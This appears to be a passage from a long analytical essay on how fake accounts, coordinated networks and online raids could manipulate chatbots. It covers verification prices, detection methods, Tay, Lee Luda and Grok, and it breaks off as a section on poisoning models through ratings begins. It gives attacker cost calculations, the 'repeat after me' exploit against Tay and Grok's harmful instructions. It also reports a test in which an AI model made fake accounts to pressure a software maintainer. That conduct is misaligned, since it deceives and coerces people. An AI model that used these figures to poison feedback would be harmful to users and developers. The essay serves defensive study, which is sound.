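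The team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. It found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass for a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, they can use an account registered wherever numbers are cheapest. Ratings of a chatbot's answers are more like the Facebook case, since other users never see who gave them. The chatbot's company can see which country a rater's number comes from, but it could hardly ignore ratings from everyone in countries where SIM cards are cheap.

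### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur explained why such checks can't fully solve the problem. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many people's computers share work or store files for one another. These systems guard against a faulty or hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers. This protection fails if one attacker can pose as many computers, because he may receive all the supposedly independent copies of the job.

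The system could test whether the computers are separate, for example by giving all of them a difficult calculation at the same time. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so an attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass it 100 times. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine to create even more identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone has about the same resources.

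The same reasoning applies to CAPTCHAs and text-message verification. A company has to choose a check that an honest user will tolerate for one free account, and an attacker with some money can pass that check a thousand times. Any system that simply counts accounts, whether through spam reports or thumbs-up clicks, therefore partly measures how much people are willing to spend.

Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a chatbot company can act as a central authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but the authority would have to ensure that each person has exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for that. A code sent by text message proves only that someone has access to a phone number. Passport checks would come closer, but they would intrude considerably on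 privacy, and many honest people would probably refuse them. In practice, most companies can only make extra identities more expensive.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker motivated by money, this gives a simple rule. An attack is worth trying as long as:

expected gain > (number of accounts needed × price per working account) + cost of labour

The expected gain is what the attacker would earn from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on ratings and limits each account's influence, so that it takes 1,000 accounts to get the chatbot to recommend a certain product. If a worker paid $10 an hour needs two minutes to set up each account and cast its votes, the labour costs about $333. The table adds the cost of phone verification at the University of Cambridge's average prices, assuming that 90% of verifications work and that the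 attacker also pays for the failures.

| Country of phone numbers | Price per verification | Verifications for 1,000 accounts | Total with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $0.10 | $111 | $444 |
| US | $0.26 | $289 | $622 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,600 | $3,933 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $5,478 | $5,811 |

An attack that would earn $5,000 if it succeeded is worth trying with US phone numbers even if its chance of success is only one in eight. With Japanese numbers, it would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. Buying the US verifications from the provider with the 21% success rate would raise their cost from $289 to about $1,240, so cheap numbers that platforms can recognise may cost the attacker more overall.

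The totals leave out the cost of email addresses and of using other people's internet connections, which make an attack more expensive. But an attacker can spread the cost of accounts over several attacks if the company doesn't catch those accounts. The number of accounts needed is also invented, and it affects the result more than any other figure. If a company halves the influence of each account, the attacker needs twice as many, which doubles both the price of the accounts and the labour.

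With UK numbers, labour makes up three quarters of the total, so the cost of an attack depends heavily on how much of the work a person has to do. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, which is evidence that convincing false identities now need less human labour. If software did all the work in the example for almost nothing, the total with UK numbers would fall from $444 to little more than $111.

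The rule is less useful for people who attack for political reasons or for fun, since they don't need to make a profit. Members of an online crowd also bring their own accounts and work for free, so both terms on the right-hand side are close to zero.

### Bulk accounts at AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, they wanted Claude's answers to train their own models. That aim is different from changing Claude, but the case shows that a buyer with enough money can get tens of thousands of accounts at a company that tries to prevent this.

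Smaller buyers seem to be interested too. SourcePulse's *SMSBazaar* describes a free tool that compares the prices and stock of phone verifications for ChatGPT accounts from up to seven suppliers and updates every minute. *SMSBazaar* doesn't report how many accounts people open this way or what they do with them. Some buyers may just want to use ChatGPT from a country where it isn't available.

### From search spam to AI answers

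Search engines faced a similar problem with links. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated a link from one page to another as a kind of vote, and anyone could create pages. Spammers built networks of sites that linked to one another, and they also left links on other people's blogs and forums. Motoyama and colleagues paid $540 for Xrumer, a program that posted spam on forums automatically. One version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages, until newer releases of some packages changed them.

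In 2005 Google and other search engines introduced a "nofollow" label that blogs could attach to links in their comments so that the links wouldn't count as votes in search rankings. Under the cost rule, this reduced the gain from spam rather than raising its cost. Comment spam continued anyway, presumably because posting cost so little that a few useful links could cover the cost of many useless ones.

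Many AI assistants now search the web before they answer, so a page can influence their answers even if nobody visits it. Some of the spam that used to target search engines now targets assistants. Someone who publishes a page doesn't need an account with the AI company, so the first cost in the rule disappears. They still have to buy a domain and write the page, but a language model can do the writing. Some marketers also use tools that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory.

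It is less clear how well flooding the web with articles influences chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites had few human readers, and NewsGuard thought they were aimed at AI models. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time.

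Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, when they asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The two studies used different chatbots and questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard tested stories the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for help spreading it, so its result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what a typical user will see.

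Alyukov and colleagues think the main cause is "data voids", topics on which there is little reliable material for an assistant to find. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated this in February 2026 by publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking. One page was enough because nobody else had written about the subject. Changing what assistants say about a major election would mean competing with thousands of news reports, but a small company's reputation might depend on a handful of pages, and a rival could write that many in an afternoon.

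## Finding accounts that secretly act together

Someone who buys a thousand fake accounts can make each one look ordinary by giving them different names, ages and internet addresses and having each do very little. Their shared purpose is harder to hide, because to be useful they have to promote the same candidate or vote for the same answer. Platforms therefore look for hidden networks by comparing what accounts do.

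### From posts to behaviour

Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as American activists on both the left and the right. The accounts deceived readers about who was posting, but many of the posts themselves broke no rules. Real Americans were posting much the same things, so a platform that banned the opinions would have silenced those Americans too.

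In 2018 Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* now defines it more narrowly, as sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic. The policy applies whatever the network's politics. When Meta finds a network, it removes the fake accounts and pages, but it may leave up a group of real people whom the operators drew in.

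An earlier version of the policy applied only to operators who mainly wanted to manipulate public debate. It also banned "inauthentic engagement", in which a network fakes the popularity of a post. This is the closest match to a group of accounts voting for the same chatbot answer, but the current version no longer lists it. The policy still bans using fake accounts to misuse the reporting system against others, which is a form of feedback weaponisation.

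Focusing on behaviour also helps against fraud. Scammers often prepare accounts long before they use them, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) points out that a dormant account has no content to classify.

### How investigators linked 70 news sites

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one takedown in unusual detail. In mid-2025 LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, registered the domains for about 70 news websites within ten weeks. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists, and each had a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake X accounts, most created in June and July, promoted the articles.

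The agency used Claude to write articles and to give real news stories a political slant, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite slants for different audiences. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Any one of the articles could have come from a small newsroom with strong views, but unrelated newsrooms are very unlikely to have published nearly the same article at nearly the same time.

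The sites also shared infrastructure, which let investigators connect them to a single operator's account. Anthropic traced the operation to the agency, banned it, and built new detection methods based on the network's behaviour. Anthropic had no control over the websites or the X accounts, so it shared identifying details that other companies could use against them. It could not confirm who had paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that a government was in charge. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles attracted little interest.

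Operators often come back after a takedown. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, suddenly stopped in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, shortly before an election there. But old cases can help investigators find new ones. In late 2025 Meta discovered an Iranian network partly through its links to earlier Iranian operations, according to The Record, and removed about 300 accounts and pages. The network had started on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram the following summer.

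### Looking for overlap

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a general method for finding such networks. The researcher first chooses a trace, an act that unrelated accounts would rarely have in common. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists some traces from the earlier paper's case studies: using the same account handle, posting several hashtags in the same order, and posting nearly identical text to push up a share price. The researcher then records which accounts left which traces, links accounts that have enough in common, and looks for clusters of linked accounts.

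To decide how much is enough, the researcher needs to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose two chatbot accounts have each rated answers to 50 prompts out of a million, and every prompt is equally likely. Each prompt that the first account rated has a 50 in 1,000,000 chance of being among the second account's, so the expected overlap is:

50 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0025 prompts

Ten shared prompts would be 4,000 times the expected number. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so the accounts are almost certainly connected in some way.

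Smaller overlaps are harder to interpret because a company has to compare so many accounts. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so even unlikely coincidences will happen among them.

| Prompts in common | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among a million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 400 | 1.25 billion |
| At least 2 | 1 in 330,000 | 1.5 million |
| At least 3 | 1 in 430 million | 1,150 |
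| At least 4 | 1 in 790 billion | 0.6 |
| At least 10 | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ | Practically none |

In this idealised case, a company could link every pair with five or more prompts in common and expect no false links at all.

Some prompts are more common than others, so unrelated accounts share more prompts by chance than they would if all prompts were equally likely. Suppose 20 of each account's 50 prompts come from a list of 100 common requests, such as a birthday message or a packing list. Two unrelated accounts will then share four prompts on average (20 × 20 ÷ 100), and about one pair in 1,500 will share ten or more. Among 500 billion pairs, that makes more than 300 million false links.

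The usual remedy is to give popular items less weight. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) does this with TF-IDF, a formula from text search. In its basic form, an item's weight depends on the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that share the item. With a million accounts, a prompt that half of them have rated gets a weight of 0.7, while one that ten have rated gets 11.5. The paper builds separate networks for five kinds of behaviour, including retweeting the same tweets and sharing the same links. Other researchers merge such networks, so that several weak signs of coordination can add up to a strong one.

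*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* finds clusters using connected components, which are groups in which every account is linked to every other, either directly or through other accounts. A single false link can add an innocent person to a coordinated group, so the researchers first remove all but the strongest links. They accept that this will miss some coordinated accounts.

An attacker can evade the comparison of pairs by having each account do very little. If a thousand accounts each cast one vote for the same answer, any two of them share only one prompt, as do 1.25 billion innocent pairs in the example. The company could still notice that a prompt that normally gets about 50 ratings has had a thousand. It would then have to find out whether the prompt was under attack or had gone viral.

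### Friendship graphs

Social networks can also look at who is friends with whom. An attacker can freely connect his fake accounts to each other, but he needs real people's consent to connect them to real accounts. SybilRank, a method that Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues published in 2012, uses this difference. It gives some trust to a few accounts that staff have checked, and every account then repeatedly divides its trust equally among its friends. SybilRank stops after a limited number of rounds, when trust has spread through most of the real network but little has reached the fake accounts, because few friendships lead to them. With more rounds, trust would spread everywhere. The method then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

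The researchers tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. They estimated that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Of the accounts Tuenti's staff had inspected because of user reports, only about 5% were fake.

SybilRank works badly if fake accounts befriend many real users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues had already found this in 2011 on Renren, a Chinese social network, where most fake accounts had many links to real users and few to each other.

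Most chat services have no friendships to analyse. A company can link accounts that share a payment card, device or phone number, but an attacker can avoid this by paying for separate ones. These links don't need an honest user's approval, so they lack the bottleneck that SybilRank relies on. Team accounts are a partial exception because the company can see who invited whom, but an attacker could create a whole team of fake colleagues.

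### Fans, activists and school classes

Activity can be highly synchronised without being abusive, as when fans of a pop group all post the same hashtag at noon or union members send a minister the same message. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) notes that detection methods nevertheless generally assume such synchronisation is abnormal. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2021) measured coordination among the most active retweeters before the UK's 2019 general election. The coordinated groups included Labour supporters, campaigners for tactical voting and women protesting against a higher pension age. The researchers treated coordination as a matter of degree and did not accuse these groups of deception. A platform that took coordination as proof of abuse would have penalised them.

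Chatbot companies would have the same problem with different people. If a teacher gives thirty pupils the same ten unusual prompts to try, their accounts will all send those prompts, probably within an hour and from the same network. The overlap test would correctly show that the accounts are almost certainly connected, but no one is pretending to be anyone else. To tell the class from an attacker, an investigator could look at what the accounts do the rest of the time. The pupils will ask about different things at home, while an attacker's accounts may do nothing else or follow a common script.

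Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest accounts if attackers are rare. Suppose attackers control 1,000 of a service's 10 million accounts, and a detector catches all of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 10,000 honest accounts, so only one flagged account in eleven belongs to an attacker. Investigators therefore need to check the results before the company bans anyone, even though this takes a lot of time.

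### Exposure and persuasion

A hidden network can reach many people without changing their minds. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and worked out how many posts from Russian influence accounts each could have seen. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was heaviest among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study covered only one platform and could have missed small effects, but it gives good reason not to judge a campaign's influence by how many accounts it had or how many people saw its posts.

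This is less reassuring for a company that trains a model on ratings. A false rating can go straight into the training data without persuading anyone. Its effect depends on how the company weighs and filters feedback, and we can't learn much about that from research on voters.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic detect

A social network usually discovers an influence operation after its posts are already circulating. An AI company may see it earlier, while the operators are still planning and writing, and their prompts can reveal a lot. Some Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide where they were, but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. However, Anthropic can't see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public sources and other companies to find out.

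OpenAI (2025) describes its approach as looking for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", much as social networks do. Such patterns were easy to see in several of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. In another case, people working for an Iranian opposition group shared no account infrastructure, but Anthropic found the same playbook in all their workspaces. Detection also depends on tips, which led OpenAI to a Kenyan user who requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and wanted them to look spontaneous.

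Sometimes AI-generated text is only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be a group of experts based in Israel. The posts led investigators to the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written. Of the 36 articles they checked there, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

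Both companies rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further. The Burke Institute reached the lower end of Category Three, and most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America that it put in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that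 used ChatGPT* (2026). But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, so the success of a campaign that uses AI may owe little to the AI.

### Using a model and changing it

The operators in these cases used models as writing and programming tools. They wanted to influence voters or readers, and nothing in the cases suggests that they were trying to change the answers other users got. Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, copying Claude's abilities into another model without permission). Attempts to change Claude through ratings or conversations are not among them.

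In the largest distillation case Anthropic has measured, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned those accounts, they quickly switched to a second set. They sent up to 3 million requests a day, a volume that is difficult to hide. But a group that wanted to skew ratings might need far fewer requests and could spread them over months.

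There is more evidence of attempts to influence models through the web. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Alyukov and colleagues found a far lower rate of 5%, probably in part because GDI deliberately looked for gaps in coverage. The models retrieved the pages containing the false claims while answering, so a company could deal with them by excluding the sites, without retraining the models.

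There is little public evidence of organised attempts to change a deployed language model through its feedback. Such attempts may be rare, since propagandists can already get much of what they want by using models as tools. But they would also be harder for outsiders to discover than propaganda, because false ratings stay in the company's own records. Propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect, so journalists and other companies can find it.

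AI companies could learn more from the networks they already catch. When a company bans a group of accounts for spreading propaganda, it could check whether the accounts had also rated answers unusually, and keep their ratings and conversations out of future training.

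## Raids by online crowds, and the Tay chatbot

A raid, such as the one-star campaign against CNN's app, is a sudden, openly organised rush of mostly real people onto one target, and it is often over before anyone can stop it. Unlike the operators of a hidden network, the people in a raid therefore don't try to make their accounts look unrelated.

Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018), in *You Know What to Do*, describe a typical raid on a YouTube video. Someone posts a link to the video on another site, often 4chan's politics board, /pol/, perhaps with the words "you know what to do". Hateful comments soon follow. The commenters return to the thread to boast, and others post screenshots of the victim's reaction. YouTube's moderators don't see the thread and mostly rely on user reports, which tend to come in after the damage has begun.

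### Measuring raids on YouTube

4chan can ban users who call for raids, so researchers can't find raids just by searching for the calls. In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) instead looked at the timing of comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that /pol/ users had linked to. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the /pol/ thread was active. The researchers examined a period 20 times as long as each thread, so if the peaks had been spread evenly, only 5% would have occurred while the thread was active. But people also link to videos that are already in the news, so not all of these peaks were raids.

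For stronger evidence, the researchers calculated the time between every post in a thread and every comment on the video, and looked for the most common gap. That gap should be close to zero if the same people are writing in both places, and it was for the videos with the highest rates of hateful comments. Videos with small gaps also tended to share commenters with other videos, which suggests that some accounts took part in more than one raid.

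A platform that knows it has been raided may be able to work out where the raid came from. *TUBERAIDER* (2023) compared the language of YouTube comments with that of several suspect communities. It identified /pol/ correctly 71% of the time and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump community on Reddit, 85% of the time. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers searched for the time gaps and numbers of comments that gave the best results.

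Hine and colleagues also followed a crowd's attempt to poison a classifier. "Operation Google" was proposed in a /pol/ thread on 22 September 2016, after Google announced machine-learning tools against trolling. Users would replace racist slurs with the names of technology companies, presumably so that the tools would miss the abuse or start to block the companies' names. That day the word "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its usual rate, but the burst had died down by 26 September. The campaign hardly reached Twitter, where its most popular hashtag appeared, on the busiest day, in five of the 3 million tweets in the researchers' sample.

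A crowd like this can gather within hours, but it soon loses interest. If a company trains its model on several months of ratings, it can look for a sudden burst and leave those days out. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, might release a version shaped by the crowd while it is still active. Limiting each account's influence does little in either case, because each member of the crowd needs to vote only once.

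### Predicting the next target

A few communities seem to start most of the trouble. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) studied 40 months of Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. They found about 22,000 posts in one community that linked to a discussion in another and drew an unusual number of people into it. A classifier judged 1,809 of these posts to be hostile. Less than 1% of communities started 74% of the resulting conflicts. The people who posted the hostile links were usually very active in their own community, while those who followed the links were less active.

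In the month after the attacks, the defenders commented less in their own community and the attackers commented there more. In the cases where the defenders became more active, they had tended to reply to the attackers directly and angrily. Arguing back may help a community recover, or communities with committed members may be more likely both to argue back and to recover.

A platform could watch a short list of communities for hostile links. The researchers' best model for predicting which links would draw a crowd had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that, given one link that drew a crowd and one that didn't, it ranks the first higher 76% of the time. However, it predicted crowds of any kind, and most were not hostile.

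Mariconti and colleagues tried to predict which videos raiders would choose, based on each video's title, tags, description, thumbnail and what people said in it. Their classifier had a high AUC of 0.94, but raiders had attacked only 85 of the 14,975 test videos. To catch about 75 of these, it had to flag roughly 2,400 videos, so about 97% of its warnings were false alarms. Raids are presumably even rarer on YouTube as a whole, which would make the share of false alarms even higher.

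The warnings were more useful for videos already posted on /pol/. Among these, about a third of the videos the classifier flagged had been raided, although it missed 31% of the raids. Much of the improvement came from the higher rate of raids, which was 16% for these videos and 0.6% in the larger test. A platform may learn more from a link on a raiding forum than from anything in the video itself. Even then, most warnings would be wrong, so the platform would have to choose mild precautions, such as alerting the uploader or holding new comments for approval.

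### Twitch's hate raids

Raids left even less time to react on Twitch, where people broadcast live video alongside an open chatroom. In the summer of 2021, attackers flooded many chats with racist and antisemitic messages. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues recorded 9,664 of the larger channels for two weeks that September and found 60 of these "hate raids". Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bot accounts, and in most raids all the messages arrived within 16 seconds.

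These raids needed few real people, but the researchers found them using lists of known bots, so they would have missed raids carried out by hand. Users of another streaming site organised a wave of manual raids in March 2022. The study also left out small channels to protect their privacy. One streamer told the researchers that raiders had attacked her chat for about three and a half hours during one broadcast.

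Raiders also used Twitch's own features against streamers. Channels can use tags to help viewers find them, and 13.5% of the raided channels had an LGBTQIA+ tag, compared with 2.4% of the others. Another paper with the same main title, *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), analysed what Twitch users wrote on Reddit about the raids. One streamer described being banned twice after strangers said they would get the channel banned and posted a forbidden link in the chat. The streamer had deleted the messages and sent Twitch screenshots, but was still waiting for an answer to the first appeal. This looks like feedback weaponisation, but with the attackers also committing the violation themselves.

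### Countermeasures

"Slow mode" limits how often each person can post in a chat. It helps against a few people who each send many messages, but about 81% of the bots that Han and colleagues found sent no more than one message in any raid, so slow mode would barely have affected them. A limit on the whole chat would slow down both the raid and ordinary conversation.

A minimum account age would have worked somewhat better, since about a quarter of the bots were at most two days old when they first posted. But 3% were at least several weeks old, so some attackers had either prepared in advance or taken over other people's accounts.

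In September 2021, Twitch let streamers combine account-age limits with phone checks. According to Twitch's *Securing your Chat with Phone and Email Verification* (2021), a streamer can require a verified number from everyone, from people chatting for the first time, or only from accounts below a chosen age, between one hour and six months. One number can verify up to five accounts, but if a channel bans one of them, it bans them all. Verifying the 32 accounts in a typical raid would cost about $8 at the average US price of 26 cents per verification. That wouldn't deter a committed attacker, but they might have to pay again for the next raid.

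Streamers can also restrict chat to people who already follow the channel, but bots can get around this by following the channel while the streamer is offline.

Many streamers shared lists of bots to ban in advance. Sery_Bot, a volunteer's program that checked chatters against such lists, reached more than 55,000 channels within two months. But the lists were far from complete. Han and colleagues started with a list of 1.3 million accounts, 516 of which posted in the raids they recorded. By searching for similar messages, they found another 1,067 bots that weren't on the list. So it had missed two thirds of the bots that got through, although it may have stopped many others from posting. Sharing a list also spreads its mistakes, because one wrong entry can ban an innocent person from thousands of channels.

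A temporary lockdown restricts a chat only while it is under attack. Streamers built their own "panic buttons" in 2021, and Twitch released an official version, Shield Mode, in November 2022. One click can limit the chat to followers or subscribers and keep out people who haven't posted there before, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch battles hate raids with new emergency 'Shield Mode'*. Moderators can also ban everyone who used a particular phrase. Nobody can press a button in time to stop a 16-second raid, but a lockdown could help against a longer raid or a second one. Two of the channels in the study were raided again within half an hour.

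There is little direct evidence that any of these measures worked. Reports of hateful conduct on Twitch rose 27% in 2021 but fell at the end of the year, after the company introduced phone checks and other measures, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch enforcement rate on reports of violations dropped to 11% in 2021*. Twitch also removed more than 15 million bots that year and sued alleged raiders, as Kotaku reported, so it is hard to say how much the phone checks contributed. One streamer suggested that people had grown tired of posting about raids. The raiders also adapted, introducing their own security checks when volunteers infiltrated their chat groups to report them.

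### The cost to newcomers

All these measures can keep out honest newcomers, and the best estimate of this effect comes from wikis. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require an account to edit. On a typical wiki, edits that someone later undid fell by 77%, from about 44 a week to 10. But edits that survived also fell, by 34%, from 617 a week to 409, so the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided.

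Even people who already had accounts contributed less, perhaps because they had fewer newcomers' edits to respond to or improve. The researchers had no suitable comparison group of wikis that kept open editing, and they warn against assuming that the results apply to such wikis, but the fall in good edits was large enough to take seriously.

Twitch has a stronger case for restricting newcomers than a wiki does, because a streamer can't undo a threat that she and her viewers have already read, while wiki editors can undo vandalism in seconds. But streamers also depend on new viewers, and one streamer worried that people would go elsewhere if they couldn't get into her chat. AI companies have an easier choice with ratings, because they can let a newcomer use a chatbot normally and wait before training on that person's votes.

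### Tay's first day

An online crowd raided Microsoft's chatbot Tay within hours of its launch on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had designed Tay to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and two messaging apps. The company wrote on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*.

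Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that before release his team had built in a lot of filtering, conducted user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot. The stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, but people who want to cause a scandal will try different things from people who want a pleasant chat.

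On launch day, /pol/ users started a thread about Tay where they swapped ideas for what to send it and posted screenshots of the results, much as they would have done in a raid on a YouTube video. Users found that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they wrote next under its own name. Tay posted more than 90,000 tweets in about 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft also deleted the worst tweets. Unlike the streamers on Twitch, Microsoft had time to react, and someone on call with the authority to switch Tay off could have ended the attack much sooner.

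Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability" in Tay. He admitted Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. He didn't explain what the vulnerability was, and Microsoft never published a technical account of how Tay worked.

### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

The "repeat after me" tweets don't show that Tay learned anything, because a program can copy text from a message without changing its weights or saving anything for later. It isn't clear whether Microsoft built this in as a feature or whether the behavior came from Tay's training data.

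Other offensive tweets were not simple repetition. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay may have got this from another user that day, or from the public data that Microsoft had partly built it from. Microsoft said it had filtered that data, but a joke like this could have slipped through. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need Tay's logs, or its answers to the same question from new users before and after the attack, but Microsoft released neither.

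Tay's tweets were also inconsistent. One called feminism a cancer and another said "i love feminism now". This is some evidence that the crowd had not pushed the whole model towards one set of opinions, but a program that stored and reused phrases from many users would produce the same kind of contradiction.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive conversations of its own. That is a fair description of the tweets, but it doesn't establish what produced them. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the misuse of a feature than like gradual learning. In the popular version of the story, Twitter taught an innocent chatbot to be racist in less than a day. Something like that may have happened, but the public evidence doesn't show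 it.

### XiaoIce, Lee Luda and Grok

Microsoft already had a successful chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users by Lee's count. XiaoIce learned from conversations, at least in the sense of reusing them, and its developers wrote in 2018 that it took 70% of its responses from its own past chats. Before adding an exchange to the database, they checked that the reply suited XiaoIce's personality and removed inappropriate content. So a chatbot can reuse what people say to it for years without becoming offensive as Tay did, if something filters the material first.

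XiaoIce still caused trouble at times. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed it from its messaging service QQ after the chatbot reportedly told a user that its "China dream" was to go to America. XiaoIce also operated under strict censorship and mostly in private chats, where a raider would have had a smaller audience. Microsoft could therefore learn little from its good record in China about how a chatbot would cope with /pol/.

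In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. About 750,000 people used it within three weeks. Members of some online forums traded tips for drawing it into sexual conversations. The chatbot also wrote that it hated lesbians. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

Luda's users may have provoked the offensive replies, but they hadn't taught it what to write. According to South Korea's privacy regulator, Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in private messages. Scatter Lab had collected the messages through its other apps, and the regulator fined the company for misusing them. Before the shutdown, the company's head had said that Luda would not learn from users until people had labeled what was acceptable. That would have been a sensible precaution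 against a raid, but the database already contained prejudiced sentences.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. For 16 hours, Grok had instructions not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, its replies were extremist too. xAI could remove the instructions without retraining the model, and did so.

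By xAI's account, Grok was echoing its users' attitude rather than their exact words. Tay's "repeat after me" tweets echoed users word for word, and Luda's replies came from data that Scatter Lab had collected before the launch. Only some of Tay's other tweets might have resulted from learning from users. If all three companies had refused to train on their users' conversations, most of these posts would probably have appeared anyway. Filtering the chatbots' posts better and switching the chatbots off sooner would have prevented more of the harm.

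## Poisoning a model through ratings of its answers

Microsoft never released Tay's logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the crowd taught the chatbot anything. Researchers can test whether false ratings change a model's answers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. They ask a model a set of questions, train it on ratings that include some false ones, and then ask the same questions again. Several teams have done this or something close to it since 2024, with success rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The formula that turns ratings into changes in the model's weights accounts for part of that range.

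### From a thumbs-up to a change in the weights

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to answer y, which the model wrote in reply to prompt x. The comparison with the reference copy, on which both KTO and DPO rely, is:

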